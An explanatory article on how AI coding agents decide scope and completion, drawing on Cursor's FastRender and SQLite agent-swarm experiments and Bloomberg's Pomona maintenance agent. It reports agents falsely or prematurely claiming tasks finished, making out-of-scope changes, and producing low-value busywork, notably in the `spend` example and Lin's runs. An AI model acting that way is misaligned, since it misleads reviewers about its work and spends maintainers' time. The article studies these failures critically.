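# How AI coding agents judge the scope and value of their own contributions

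## What a coding agent has to decide before, during and after a task

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code and repeats these steps until the run ends. Earlier programming assistants completed the line or block a developer was typing, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as finding and fixing a bug, and returns a set of changes for a person to accept or reject. These tools spread quickly after early 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for the traces that agents leave, and estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent had adopted one by February 2026.

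Delegating a task to an agent also means delegating some decisions, including what falls within the task's scope and when the task is done. How well the agent can make these decisions depends on what information the model receives, which depends on how the agent works.

### The loop and the harness

A hypothetical program, `spend`, reads a file of expenses and prints their average. A user reports that it crashes when the file is empty, and a developer passes the report to a coding agent.

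The model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, opens files and runs commands for it. The harness builds a prompt from its own instructions, a list of tools, any instruction files in the project and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "run `spend report` on an empty file". The harness runs the command, adds the output (here an error message) to the prompt and calls the model again. The next replies may be requests to read the source code, then edit it, then run the tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI use the same cycle.

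Each call carries the conversation so far, so the prompt keeps growing. It has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model can read and write in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, enough to fill the window. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction. A developer who limits the scope of a task by typing "leave the file parser alone" in the first message can't count on that sentence still being in the prompt three hours later. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again with every request.

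### From issue to merge

The code for `spend` is in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. The user's bug report is an issue in that repository. An edit appears as a diff, a list of the lines it removes and adds. The test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Each test passes or fails, and it covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down. Nobody wrote a test that gives `spend` an empty file, so the suite passes even though the program crashes on one.

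A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains the diff, a description and a request to include the change in the project. A continuous integration service runs the test suite and other automatic checks on the change and reports whether they passed. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then reads the diff and either asks for changes, closes the pull request or merges it into the project's code.

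Agents can do the author's share of the work on a pull request. GitHub's *Delegating tasks to Copilot* describes a single command that makes the agent create a branch (a separate line of work in the repository), open a draft pull request and continue working in the background. Reading the result takes a maintainer time whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### How a run ends

By default, a run ends when the model replies with text and requests no tool. The harness checks only for a tool call and, finding none, returns control to the user without examining the work. The last message often reads like a report ("Fixed the crash on empty files"), but the loop would end in the same way if the message were false. GitHub's *The agent loop* says of Copilot CLI: "The model is the decision-maker for when to stop." The harness makes no hidden calls to check completion. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*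 (2026) gives much the same stop criterion for an ordinary prompt to Claude Code, where the run ends when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more information.

Some harnesses require the model to finish more deliberately, by calling a tool. In Copilot's autopilot mode, which is for work without a person at the keyboard, the tool is named `task_complete`. If the model stops without calling it, the harness inserts a message saying that the task is not yet marked as complete and that the model should continue. The message also tells the model not to call the tool while steps remain, to settle open questions by making decisions, and to try to resolve errors. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents in its experiments a similar tool, with one field for whether the tests passed and another for the reason if the agent could not verify its work. Such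 fields make the agent's answer explicit and easier to audit, but the answer still comes from the model that did the work, as it does when the model just stops calling tools.

It is unreliable to let a model decide when its own work is done if models grade themselves generously. In *Long-running Agents*, an engineer's account of current practice, Osmani (2026) holds that a model asked whether it is done answers yes too often. This is a practitioner's observation without measurements, but it is one reason harness builders have added checks outside the working model.

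Claude Code's `/goal` command is a check of this kind. The user writes a condition, and after each turn the harness sends the condition and the conversation to an evaluator, a second and usually smaller model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If the result is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn, using the evaluator's reason as guidance. OpenAI added a comparable feature to Codex in April 2026, and according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, all major harnesses now have the command. The evaluator is only partly separate from the agent. As Anthropic explains, it runs no commands and reads no files, so it can judge only what the agent has already shown in the conversation. Users can instead attach a script that runs every time the agent tries to stop. The script can run the tests itself, but it checks only what its author included.

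Finally, a run can end because its budget runs out. Harnesses can cap turns, tokens, time or money, and the cap applies even if the work is unfinished. Anthropic describes an agent repairing three failing tests in four turns; a cap of two turns would have stopped it before its first edit. Chen and colleagues allowed 80 steps and also stopped a run after three consecutive replies without a tool call. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Setting limits* that its evaluation software still scores runs that hit a limit, almost always as incorrect. A user can also interrupt a run, and an error such as a lost login can end it.

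### Four judgements

When to stop is the most visible decision, but three others also shape what a reviewer sees. In each case, the agent has some information to guide it but usually lacks something an experienced project member would know.

| Judgement | What the agent can go by | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to take | The prompt, open issues, failing tests, notes in the code about unfinished work | How many users have the problem, what the maintainers plan to drop or rewrite, who is already working on it |
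| How much to change | The wording of the issue, instruction files, the style of the surrounding code | Which parts the maintainers regard as settled, how long a diff they are willing to read |
| Whether it is finished | Test results, compiler errors, its own trial runs of the program | Cases without a test, what the person who reported the bug would accept as fixed |
| Whether it is worth having | Comments on the issue, contribution rules if the project has written any | The review queue, the hours that reviewers have, what else they could do with them |

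In everyday use, a person makes the first judgement by assigning the issue. The agent has to make it when the prompt is open ("improve this codebase") or when it works through a queue on its own. Even with an assigned issue, the agent still has some of this judgement to make, because the issue may be out of date.

Developers increasingly write down what an outsider to their project would not know. They put commands, coding conventions and testing rules in instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the agent's prompt. These files help because agents otherwise lack this knowledge. Robbes and colleagues cite a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers working with the agent in the code editor Cursor. The main barrier to success was the agent's lack of project-specific or unwritten knowledge, and supplying it improved the results. The study was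 small, and an instruction file can include only what someone has noticed the agent needs to be told.

The third judgement has the best evidence, since a failing test or a crash is feedback that the model did not write. Osmani advises putting the conditions for "done" in a file before the run starts, so that the agent cannot redefine them along the way. The fourth judgement has the worst evidence, because no command can measure what a change is worth to the project or what an hour of a maintainer's attention is worth. GitHub recommends autopilot for well-defined work such as writing tests, and cautions that tasks needing nuanced judgement along the way may end in changes that are unusable without rework.

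### What training on tests rewards

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more frequent. For coding agents, the score commonly comes from tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the reward for passing all tests a "standard recipe". The company Together AI published the version it used in 2025 to train an open coding agent called DeepSWE. A patch earns 1 if it passes every test in a selected sample within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The sample includes tests that passed before the patch, which catch new damage, and tests that failed before it, which show whether the repair works.

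In training, the model is given its task, so it gets no practice in choosing one. A three-line patch and a three-hundred-line patch both score 1 if they pass the tests, and the score doesn't account for a reviewer's time. The model ends the attempt by calling a finishing tool, but the tests set the score, so saying "I could not verify this" adds nothing to it. Some of the tests fail on the original code, so an attempt that changes nothing always scores 0, and "no change needed" is never the right answer.

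There is still little evidence on whether models carry these habits into real work. *PreciseCoder* (2026) analyzes training runs and points to rewards based only on unit tests (tests of single pieces of code) as a root cause of needless changes to programs that were already correct. Chen and colleagues blame training agents to complete tasks when agents carry on long after their own error messages show that they cannot finish. This is their interpretation, because they compared models that were already trained and did not vary the training.

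Other groups have tried to remedy this by penalising each edited line in the reward, but according to *PreciseCoder* such rewards can be hard to optimise and may reduce test-passing performance. Xu and colleagues instead give more weight to the tests that few attempts pass, which gives a finer signal of whether a patch works but doesn't address its size or worth.

### One bug report, five outcomes

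The issue for `spend` reads: "`spend report` crashes on an empty file. It should print 'no entries'." The crash occurs because the function `average` divides the sum of the expenses by their number, which is zero when the file is empty. Chen and colleagues use a crash on empty input to illustrate their own experiment. It is a suitable example because the repair is so easy that only the judgements can go wrong. The existing tests pass in all five outcomes because no test uses an empty file.

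In the good outcome, the agent runs the report command on an empty file and sees the crash. It adds two lines to make the command print "no entries" and stop before the division. It writes a test that runs the whole command on an empty file, runs the full suite, and says in the pull request what it changed and how it checked the change.

In the second, the agent adds the comment "the list must not be empty" above `average`. The comment is true and harmless, but the program still crashes, and a maintainer has to open the pull request, wait for continuous integration, work out why the comment is there and decide whether to merge it. This is a trivial change, meaning one that may be correct but is worth less to the project than the effort of reviewing it.

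The comment is one line and the good fix adds two lines to the program, so size does not distinguish them. A change is trivial when the project gains too little from it to justify the reviewer's time, some of which is the same for a diff of any length. A large change can therefore be trivial too, such as a pull request that reorders the imports in forty files without benefiting anyone. The gain also depends on the project. Correcting one sentence in the public manual of a popular library may save thousands of readers from a mistake. An agent can count the lines of its diff with one command, but it has no command for measuring whether the change is worth reviewing.

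The third outcome contains the good fix along with other changes. While reading the code, the agent finds the file parser clumsy and replaces it, renames several functions, and adds a setting for the wording of the "no entries" message. These changes come to 600 lines across 14 files. Some of them may be improvements, but they are outside the scope of the issue. The reviewer has to find the two-line fix among them, and a mistake in the new parser would affect every user of `spend`, including those who never had an empty file. Maintainers do refuse patches that pass the tests, and could refuse this one.

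In the fourth, the agent changes `average` so that it returns "no value" for an empty list, writes a test for that function alone, sees it pass and reports that the crash is fixed. The report command now crashes when it tries to print "no value" as an amount with two decimals. This is both premature completion and a false completion claim. An outside evaluator with the condition "all tests pass" would have accepted the work. The condition "`spend report` on an empty file prints 'no entries'" would have forced the agent to run the command the user had complained about.

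In the last case, another developer fixed the crash a week earlier but forgot to close the issue, so the best contribution is an empty diff. The agent runs the command, sees "no entries", and reports that the issue can be closed. Chen and colleagues included this situation in their experiment as a control, and they count the agent as correct if it checks the behaviour and reports the mismatch. An agent that assumes the issue is still accurate adds a second guard in front of the first. The two new lines pass every test but have no effect, and a maintainer still has to read the pull request.

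## Cursor's browser project: agents that chose their own tasks

The user who reported the crash in `spend` also chose the agent's task. In late 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the code-editor company Cursor, asked agents to write a web browser from scratch in the programming language Rust. A browser has thousands of parts, so the agents had to choose for themselves which one to build next.

Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that he chose a browser because it is complex, it has detailed public specifications and people can see at a glance how well it works (Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). He wanted to see how large groups of agents behave, and never meant people to use the browser, which is called FastRender. He rebuilt the harness whenever the agents went wrong. He described the work in two posts on Cursor's site, *Scaling long-running autonomous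 coding* in January 2026 and the more detailed *Towards self-driving codebases* in February.

### Five ways of dividing the work

Lin tried five arrangements in turn. They differ in who picked the tasks and who could declare the work finished.

| Arrangement | Who chose the tasks | Who declared the work done |
|---|---|---|
| One agent told to keep going | The agent, from its own plan | The agent, until Lin overruled it |
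| Equal agents with a shared task file | Each agent for itself | Each agent for its own task, nobody for the browser |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner set the deliverables, the executor split them into tasks | The judge |
| One continuous executor with workers | The executor | The executor |
| Recursive planners with isolated workers | The planners | Each worker for its own task; Lin ended the run |

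The single agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Lin asked it for a detailed plan of a browser engine and typed "keep going" whenever it stopped. It stopped often and announced success while most of the browser was still missing. It also lost track of what it was doing and got stuck on complicated details, although it wrote good code in small pieces. Lin then had the agent work out which jobs depended on others, and he manually started agents on jobs that could run in parallel. These agents produced more, but the results were hardly better, because the agents could not communicate or comment on the project as a whole. After a switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and later GPT-5.2, the harness could build a simple browser without JavaScript. One agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser, so Lin began running many at once.

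The first group had no leader. Each agent opened a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock, which lets only one program at a time change a file, was meant to keep two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three, because most of them were waiting. Lin then replaced the locks with a system that let any agent read the file at any time and rejected a write only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable but didn't fix what Lin considers the deeper problem.

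The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for building something from end to end, and work went on for long periods without progress. Such stalls are hard to notice from outside because every commit (a saved change in the repository's history) may be correct and each agent can truthfully report a finished task. Small changes can be worth having, and Bloomberg's agent Pomona looks for them on purpose, but in Lin's experiment they replaced the work that the browser depended on.

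Lin then gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote an approach and a list of deliverables. An executor was responsible for getting all of it built and assigned tasks to workers, who focused only on those tasks. When the executor finished, a separate judge agent decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also fixed in advance, so agents that started in a bad direction kept going until the next round.

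To make the system more flexible, Lin removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went. Several measures kept it from drifting: it rewrote its notes file instead of adding to it, summarised its conversation when the context window filled up, and was encouraged throughout to question its assumptions. Lin also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor then developed what he calls pathological behaviours. It paused at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself, merged the workers' changes badly and claimed to be finished too early. Lin blames overload, since this one agent had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review, edit, merge and decide when to stop. He may well be right, but because he removed the planner and the judge at the same time, the loss of the judge may also have contributed to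 the false claims of completion.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can assign part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single report covering what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns, and the planner uses the report to decide what to do next. Lin had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, but he removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. His two posts differ on whether the final design included a judge. The January post describes one at the end of every cycle, but in February Lin wrote that he had dropped it before reaching that design.

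### Was the lack of an owner to blame?

Lin attributes the small changes to the lack of hierarchy. No agent was responsible for the difficult parts, and agents kept to changes that would not conflict with other agents' changes. Coordination improved after a single agent was given responsibility for the whole plan, which is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence is thin, though. Lin read logs and changed whatever seemed wrong, and he gives no figures for the size of the equal agents' changes or the number of hard tasks they passed over. When he separated the roles, he also added a judge and would have needed new prompts, and he says prompts matter more than the harness or the model. The models also changed. The equal agents probably ran on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, but Lin doesn't say which, and he found GPT-5.2 much better at long unattended work. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take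 shortcuts.

Two of Lin's observations suggest a different cause for the agents' caution. The continuous executor was responsible for the whole project and had no peers to conflict with, yet it also refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. And when a prompt asked for "many" tasks, agents created only a few, which Lin describes as a conservative default. If agents with clear ownership are also cautious, the caution may come from the model, and the equal roles may only have failed to counteract it.

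By July 2026 Lin was giving a similar explanation himself. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* he writes that agents have learned, from working in existing codebases with people watching, to leave core code alone even when it needs to change. He has no experiment to support that either. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to keep the model, the goal and the rest of the prompt fixed, vary only the roles, and count the hard tasks that agents attempted.

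### What the wording changed

With hundreds of agents at work, a vague phrase in the instructions could misdirect a great deal of labour. Early versions told the agents to fix bugs and implement the official web standards, copies of which were in the repository. The phrase "spec implementation" led agents to work on obscure, rarely used features. A standard covers features that nearly every page needs as well as those that hardly any page uses, with little to indicate which are which. An agent has to judge a feature's worth itself, because no command can do so for it. The agents misjudged it here while doing technically demanding work, so their caution was not the only thing that kept them from useful tasks.

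Instructions about quantity worked better when they gave a number. "Generate many tasks" produced only a few, whereas "Generate 20-100 tasks" made the agents more ambitious and, according to Lin, changed their wider behaviour as well. Prohibitions such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" had more effect than reminders to finish (a TODO is a note in the code about work left for later). Agents given checklists concentrated on the listed items and neglected everything else.

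The agents also did not share expectations that Lin had never thought to write down. They paid too little attention to speed until he added explicit instructions and enforced time limits. He had asked for a browser "from scratch" without defining the phrase, and the agents used existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. He solved this problem in a later run by listing the forbidden libraries.

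Some of these choices were reasonable given what the agent could see. One agent needed a JavaScript engine to continue its work while others were still writing the project's own, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, and planned for it to be replaced later. Another switched JavaScript off behind a setting while the engine was unfinished, and Lin had to demonstrate the browser to Willison without JavaScript. A worker sees one task, and for that task both decisions saved time. Someone who wanted a browser written from scratch, or one that could run ordinary web pages, would have judged them differently.

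Lin's quality rule had the clearest effect on scope. At first he required the whole project to be correct before every commit, so a single typo could hold up hundreds of agents. Workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated errors, and many tried to fix the same error at once and interfered with each other's repairs. Lin dropped the rule and let small errors remain until an agent fixed them. He reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, and he accepts that a release would need a separate clean-up pass.

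Lin gives no measurements of these effects, and he was adjusting the prompts to make the project succeed, not to compare them. His observations are still useful because many of them describe a specific instruction and a visible change in what the agents did next.

### A run that only a person could end

Lin told Willison that once a run of the final system had begun, he could not steer it, only stop it. After a planner judges its part finished, it still receives reports from workers, and each report can prompt it to plan more work.

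During the interview, Lin presented a run responsible for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. After almost 46 hours, its status line showed 232 finished tasks, 111 in progress, and nine planners, none of which had finished. One of the tasks in progress, labeled "Stretch", was to speed up pages in an outdated format. That may have been a good idea, but the harness had no step for checking whether CSS already worked well enough for the agents to stop.

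Lin's January list of unsolved problems included agents that "occasionally run for far too long" and the system's continuing need for periodic fresh starts to counter drift. Running too long does less harm on a browser project, which hardly ever runs out of real work. Willison reckoned that after JavaScript there would be enough further technologies to add to occupy agents for years. The experiment therefore couldn't show what the planners would do once the valuable work was finished. On a project with a definite end, such as `spend`, a design in which every report prompts more planning could easily keep producing changes that nobody needs.

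### The output figures and the code behind them

Lin wrote in the January post that the run lasted close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote of more than three million lines. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, nindalf, quoted and disputed Truell's post. Willison later put the figure at about 1.6 million lines. The repository held nearly 30,000 commits by 23 January, and the system made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak.

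On 16 January, a developer writing as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser, but the compiler stopped with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) also reports that the project's automatic checks were failing, that recent pull requests had been merged anyway, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly.

At the peak rate, a hundred commits is six minutes of work. A system that tolerates small errors may always contain some, even if each one disappears quickly. That fits Lin's description of a steady error rate, but it can also leave a user with nothing that runs. The critic's further guess that the agents never ran the compiler seems too strong, because the activity log in Willison's interview, recorded six days later, shows them running Rust's compile check.

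Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness "can occasionally leave the repo in an incomplete state but does converge", and that the repo was in such a state at the time of the January post. He had since merged a newer version that fixed the build and the checks. Readers asked whether an agent or a person had made the repairs. One found a commit that showed at least some involvement by Cursor's agent, but the discussion did not settle the question.

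The newer version did run. In a link post on 19 January, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) described building it on a Mac and opening two pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's blog was legible but had an extra closing quotation mark. So the agents had produced a browser that displayed real pages, imperfectly, within days of a snapshot that wouldn't compile. Truell said it "kind of works". In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said he would not yet delete Chrome for it.

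Commenters also disagreed about whether FastRender was built "from scratch". nindalf found libraries from Servo, an existing browser engine, among its dependencies and concluded that FastRender merely called code people had written. Another commenter answered that the project used Servo's code only for limited jobs, such as splitting HTML into its basic elements, and had its own code for most of the page layout. Lin conceded that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves and said he had begun removing the libraries, but he rejected the charge that the agents had only connected existing pieces.

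Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed with Lin on that last point and thought it made the result worse. Writing as polyglotfacto, he examined the agents' design document for the rendering loop, the cycle in which a browser runs a page's scripts and redraws the screen. The HTML standard treats redrawing as a task like any other, and after each task the browser must process a queue of small follow-up jobs. The agents' document instead made redrawing a separate step after the queue. A browser that gets this wrong can run parts of a page in an order that the page's author did not expect. Terzian said the overall design could never support a real web engine, and he argued that a judge agent cannot replace a human reviewer who owns the code. He also offered Cursor his help, so he has some interest in the matter, but any reader can check his point about the standard.

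The agents had few ways to notice a mistake like this. They could consult the standards, run the compiler and compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. But a badly designed loop can still compile, and a screenshot doesn't show the order in which a page's scripts ran.

A month later, the consultancy Software Improvement Group ran the code through Sigrid, its analysis tool, and published the results in *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). FastRender scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, which put it among the worst 5 per cent of systems the company sees. The company estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-maintained codebase. It sells Sigrid and did not test how well the browser displays pages, but its finding that the components are tightly entangled agrees with what Terzian saw when reading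 the code.

The same analysis valued FastRender at about 110 person-years of work, based on how fast an average team writes Rust. This estimate again relies on the amount of code, and it assumes that the browser needed that much. Embedding-shapes gave some reason to doubt this assumption by directing a single Codex agent for three days to build a browser. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the result had 20,000 lines, used no outside Rust libraries, and drew his blog correctly except for a missing image. FastRender was attempting more, including its own JavaScript engine, and the smaller project had a skilled person choosing the next step. The comparison can't show which method is more efficient, but it does show that the number of lines is a poor measure of how close a project is to displaying a page.

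### A person approves the plan

Cursor began offering long-running agents to customers in February 2026 and again let people decide part of what the agents work on. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a plan and waits for approval before it starts, because a slightly wrong assumption can ruin a long run. Several agents then check each other's work.

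Cursor reports that these agents produced much larger pull requests than its other agents and that customers merged them at a comparable rate. A merge rate doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading, or whether anyone read the whole diff. One customer described coming back to a 151,000-line pull request. Another gave the same bug to an ordinary agent and to a long-running one. The ordinary agent fixed it fairly quickly, while the long-running agent also looked for unusual cases, repaired similar faults elsewhere and wrote more tests. He was delighted, but a maintainer who had asked only for the fix might see the same problem as in the 600-line repair to `spend`.

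### The swarm of summer 2026

In July 2026 Lin conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and presented a new harness. This time he compared it with the old one, using the same models and time limit for both. Agents in each harness had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code or the internet, and they did not know that Lin would grade the result with SQLite's own collection of millions of test queries.

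After four hours, the new harness passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11 and 77 per cent. All the runs with the new harness later reached 100 per cent. The difference was largest with Grok 4.5, which served as both planner and worker.

| Grok 4.5 run | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Paused before the end of the second hour | Four hours to reach 80 per cent of the tests |
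| Commits | 68,000 | About one seventieth of the old pace |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Judging the two runs by their commits would have favored the worse one. The old run had more conflicts than commits, and Lin reads most of its activity as busywork. Line counts can also mislead. With Fable 5 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one used 9,908, so a maintainer of the old version would have had more than six times as much code to read. Lin still introduces the new system by citing its peak of about 1,000 commits a second.

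Several of the changes to the harness govern who makes decisions. Planners must now make design decisions themselves, and each question may be settled in only one branch of the project. Under the old harness, planners unknowingly duplicated work, which is probably why there were three SQL packages. Decisions now go into shared documents that the code refers to. When two workers change the same lines, a neutral agent resolves the conflict, because workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own.

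Lin also allowed the agents to make changes that break other parts of the program. An agent that considers a change to core code worthwhile may make a focused patch outside its assigned task and leave a comment explaining why. Other parts of the program then fail to compile, and the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt their own code. In the browser project, agents had left their tasks because of the rule about perfect commits. Leaving a task is now an allowed exception with a stated purpose, and it counters the agents' habit of making only safe changes.

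Cursor also brought back review. Some review agents read a worker's whole transcript, some only its output and some only the code, and a few ran on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but their mistakes differed enough that they worked better in combination. Lin suspects that these reviews did much to keep quality up, and he thinks they use few resources compared with the work they check. Anthropic also came to rely on separate evaluators in its long-running harnesses.

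This comparison is far better evidence than the browser project offered, but it tests all the changes together, so it can't show whether the new reviews, the permission to edit core code or the rules for planners made the difference. It doesn't test the original claim about equal agents either, because both harnesses had planners and workers. The results also depended on the model. With some models, the old harness reached 77 per cent in four hours, and Lin left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the comparison because it fell into runaway spirals that he had no time to fix with new prompts.

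The task was also easier for the planners than building a browser. The manual specified what the database had to do, so the agents had to divide and order the work but seldom had to judge whether a feature was worth building. Lin reviewed each run by hand for cheating and shortcuts. He has published the code from one further run, in which Opus 4.8 worked on its own, and says that the code looks great at first glance but that Cursor has not yet analysed it in depth.

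## Bloomberg's Pomona: an agent that looks for small maintenance work

A team at the financial-data company Bloomberg wanted an agent to make about one small, safe change a day, the kind that Cursor's agents kept making and nobody there wanted. Any long-lived program collects minor faults that engineers notice and leave alone, such as unused functions and outdated comments. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds these faults, ranks them and repairs them in small pull requests. Five of the seven authors work at Bloomberg.

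### How Pomona finds and makes a change

Pomona consists of three text files that any coding agent can read. One has instructions for scanning the code, another has instructions for repairing it, and the third is a backlog of tasks. Each run begins with the repair instructions. If the backlog has no easy tasks left, the agent scans for new ones first.

In the version that Bloomberg evaluated, a scan starts three sub-agents:

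- One works with ruff, a linter (a program that checks code for suspicious or untidy patterns), and with mypy, which checks that functions receive the kind of data they expect. It proposes stricter rules for both.
- One searches for notes marked TODO or FIXME, comments that contradict the code beside them, and dead code, such as unused imports and lines that can never run.
- One looks for modules without tests, functions longer than 50 lines and breaches of the team's coding standards.

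This version of Pomona did not check for outdated dependencies, the outside libraries that a program uses. Three engineers asked for this check in a survey, and Williams and colleagues think a team could easily add it.

The agent removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by benefit and ease of review.

| | Easy to review | Hard to review |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Do first | Worth doing, plan the split |
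| Low benefit | Quick wins | Parking lot, do not pick |

Bloomberg's instructions define a high-benefit change as one that catches or prevents real bugs, reduces maintenance or makes developers' work easier, for example through clearer error messages. They define a change as easy to review if a tool can make it automatically, if it is repetitive enough to scan quickly, if it stays within one file or rule, or if it doesn't change the program's behaviour. A TODO note for work that is already done therefore goes under "do first", and one that needs investigation goes under "worth doing".

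The agent takes the first task from the highest group, makes the change and runs the tests and the linter. It should aim for about ten changed lines. If the task needs more, the agent does one part and adds the rest to the backlog as new tasks. It then opens a pull request with an emoji in the title to show that an AI wrote it, and an engineer decides whether to merge it.

### Three months with one team

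A single team used Pomona from mid-March to mid-June 2026. Williams and colleagues do not disclose which model it ran on. A team member started every run by hand to control how many pull requests arrived. Pomona normally chose the task, but six of the pull requests were for tasks a team member had added to the backlog.

Pomona produced 39 pull requests in 55 working days, and the team merged 32 of them (82 per cent). The team merged 28 without asking for further commits and 25 without any discussion beyond the compulsory review. Half of the 39 were closed or merged within 2 hours and 14 minutes.

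Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created because someone ran Pomona again before anyone had reviewed its previous pull request. Excluding these, the team merged 32 of 35 pull requests. It rejected two over formatting and closed one without comment, so no one recorded rejecting a change because it wasn't worth making. Pomona now skips any task that an open pull request already covers.

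The agent often exceeded the ten-line target in its written instructions. The median pull request changed 37 lines in four files, and the largest changed 168 lines. Most of the long ones applied a single linter rule to a whole file or directory. Nine exceeded 100 lines, and the team merged more than half of these within one business day. The team later raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer, so the limit no longer depends on the agent following instructions.

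Of the 39 pull requests, 26 fixed violations of ruff's rules, five added tests, three removed dead code and five did other work specific to the repository. Pomona took 31 tasks from "do first" and eight from "quick wins", and did not get to "worth doing".

### Why the hard work stays in the backlog

Pomona sorts tasks into groups without scoring them, but hypothetical scores make the effect of such a ranking easier to see. For example, a team could rate possible changes to `spend`, the expenses program, from 1 to 5 for benefit and for ease of review, then multiply the two ratings.

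| Change to `spend` | Benefit | Ease | Product | Group in Pomona's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a function that nothing calls | 2 | 5 | 10 | Quick wins |
| Redesign how the program stores amounts | 5 | 1 | 5 | Worth doing |
| Sort the imports in one file | 1 | 4 | 4 | Quick wins |

Both methods rank the dead code first. Multiplication at least ranks the redesign above the imports. Pomona's table ranks the redesign last because it puts every quick win ahead of every change that is hard to review, however large the benefit.

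The rule has a good argument behind it when reviewers are short of time. Suppose a change with ease 5 takes ten minutes to review and one with ease 1 takes fifty. In fifty minutes a reviewer can approve five removals of dead code, with a total benefit of 10, or one redesign with a benefit of 5. Choosing the highest product gets the most benefit from each hour of review if the benefits can be added together, but often they can't. If `spend` can't handle a second currency without the redesign, no number of deleted functions will make up for skipping it. And if developers keep building on the old design, the redesign takes more work the longer it waits.

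A change with ease 1 could wait indefinitely. It can never score above 5 on this scale, so Pomona picks it only when nothing with a higher score is left, and a project under active development keeps producing small faults. When the easy tasks run out, Pomona scans for more before it considers a hard one, and applying a linter rule to one directory creates follow-up tasks for the others.

The agent can also overrate the benefit of a change. Williams and colleagues say that cosmetic changes, such as reordering imports, should rank below changes that prevent bugs. But in their published excerpt from the team's backlog, a rule that sorts imports appears under "do first", to be introduced one directory at a time.

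The same ranking helps explain why the team merged so many of Pomona's changes. Reviewers need little reason to approve a change that takes a minute to check and is unlikely to break anything. Pomona selects for such changes, so we would expect a high merge rate even if the benefits were small.

### What the authors claim for small changes

Williams and colleagues argue that small changes build trust, and that engineers care about this kind of work but can't find time for it. They don't claim that Pomona solves difficult problems. They also argue that reviewers' time is a far tighter limit than the speed at which agents write code, and the team's decision to accept at most one pull request a day supports this.

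Evidence about demand came from 12 engineers in Bloomberg's developer-tools teams who had not used Pomona. After seeing a diagram and a short description, nine thought it would be useful and ten wanted to try it. Ten named small diffs among its most appealing features, ten named the focus on code quality, and only seven named the automatic finding and fixing of tasks. Eight said they would review two or three of its pull requests a week.

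Some engineers doubted the value of the work. One feared "gratuitous churn" from tasks that were valid but "not relevant enough to care about", and another said that some faults need large-scale restructuring. Williams and colleagues reply that ten engineers still wanted to try the tool, which they take to mean that these jobs go undone mainly for lack of time, not because engineers see little value in them. That seems a lot to infer from reactions to a description, since none of the 12 had reviewed one of Pomona's pull requests. An engineer may also want to try a free tool without thinking its work important.

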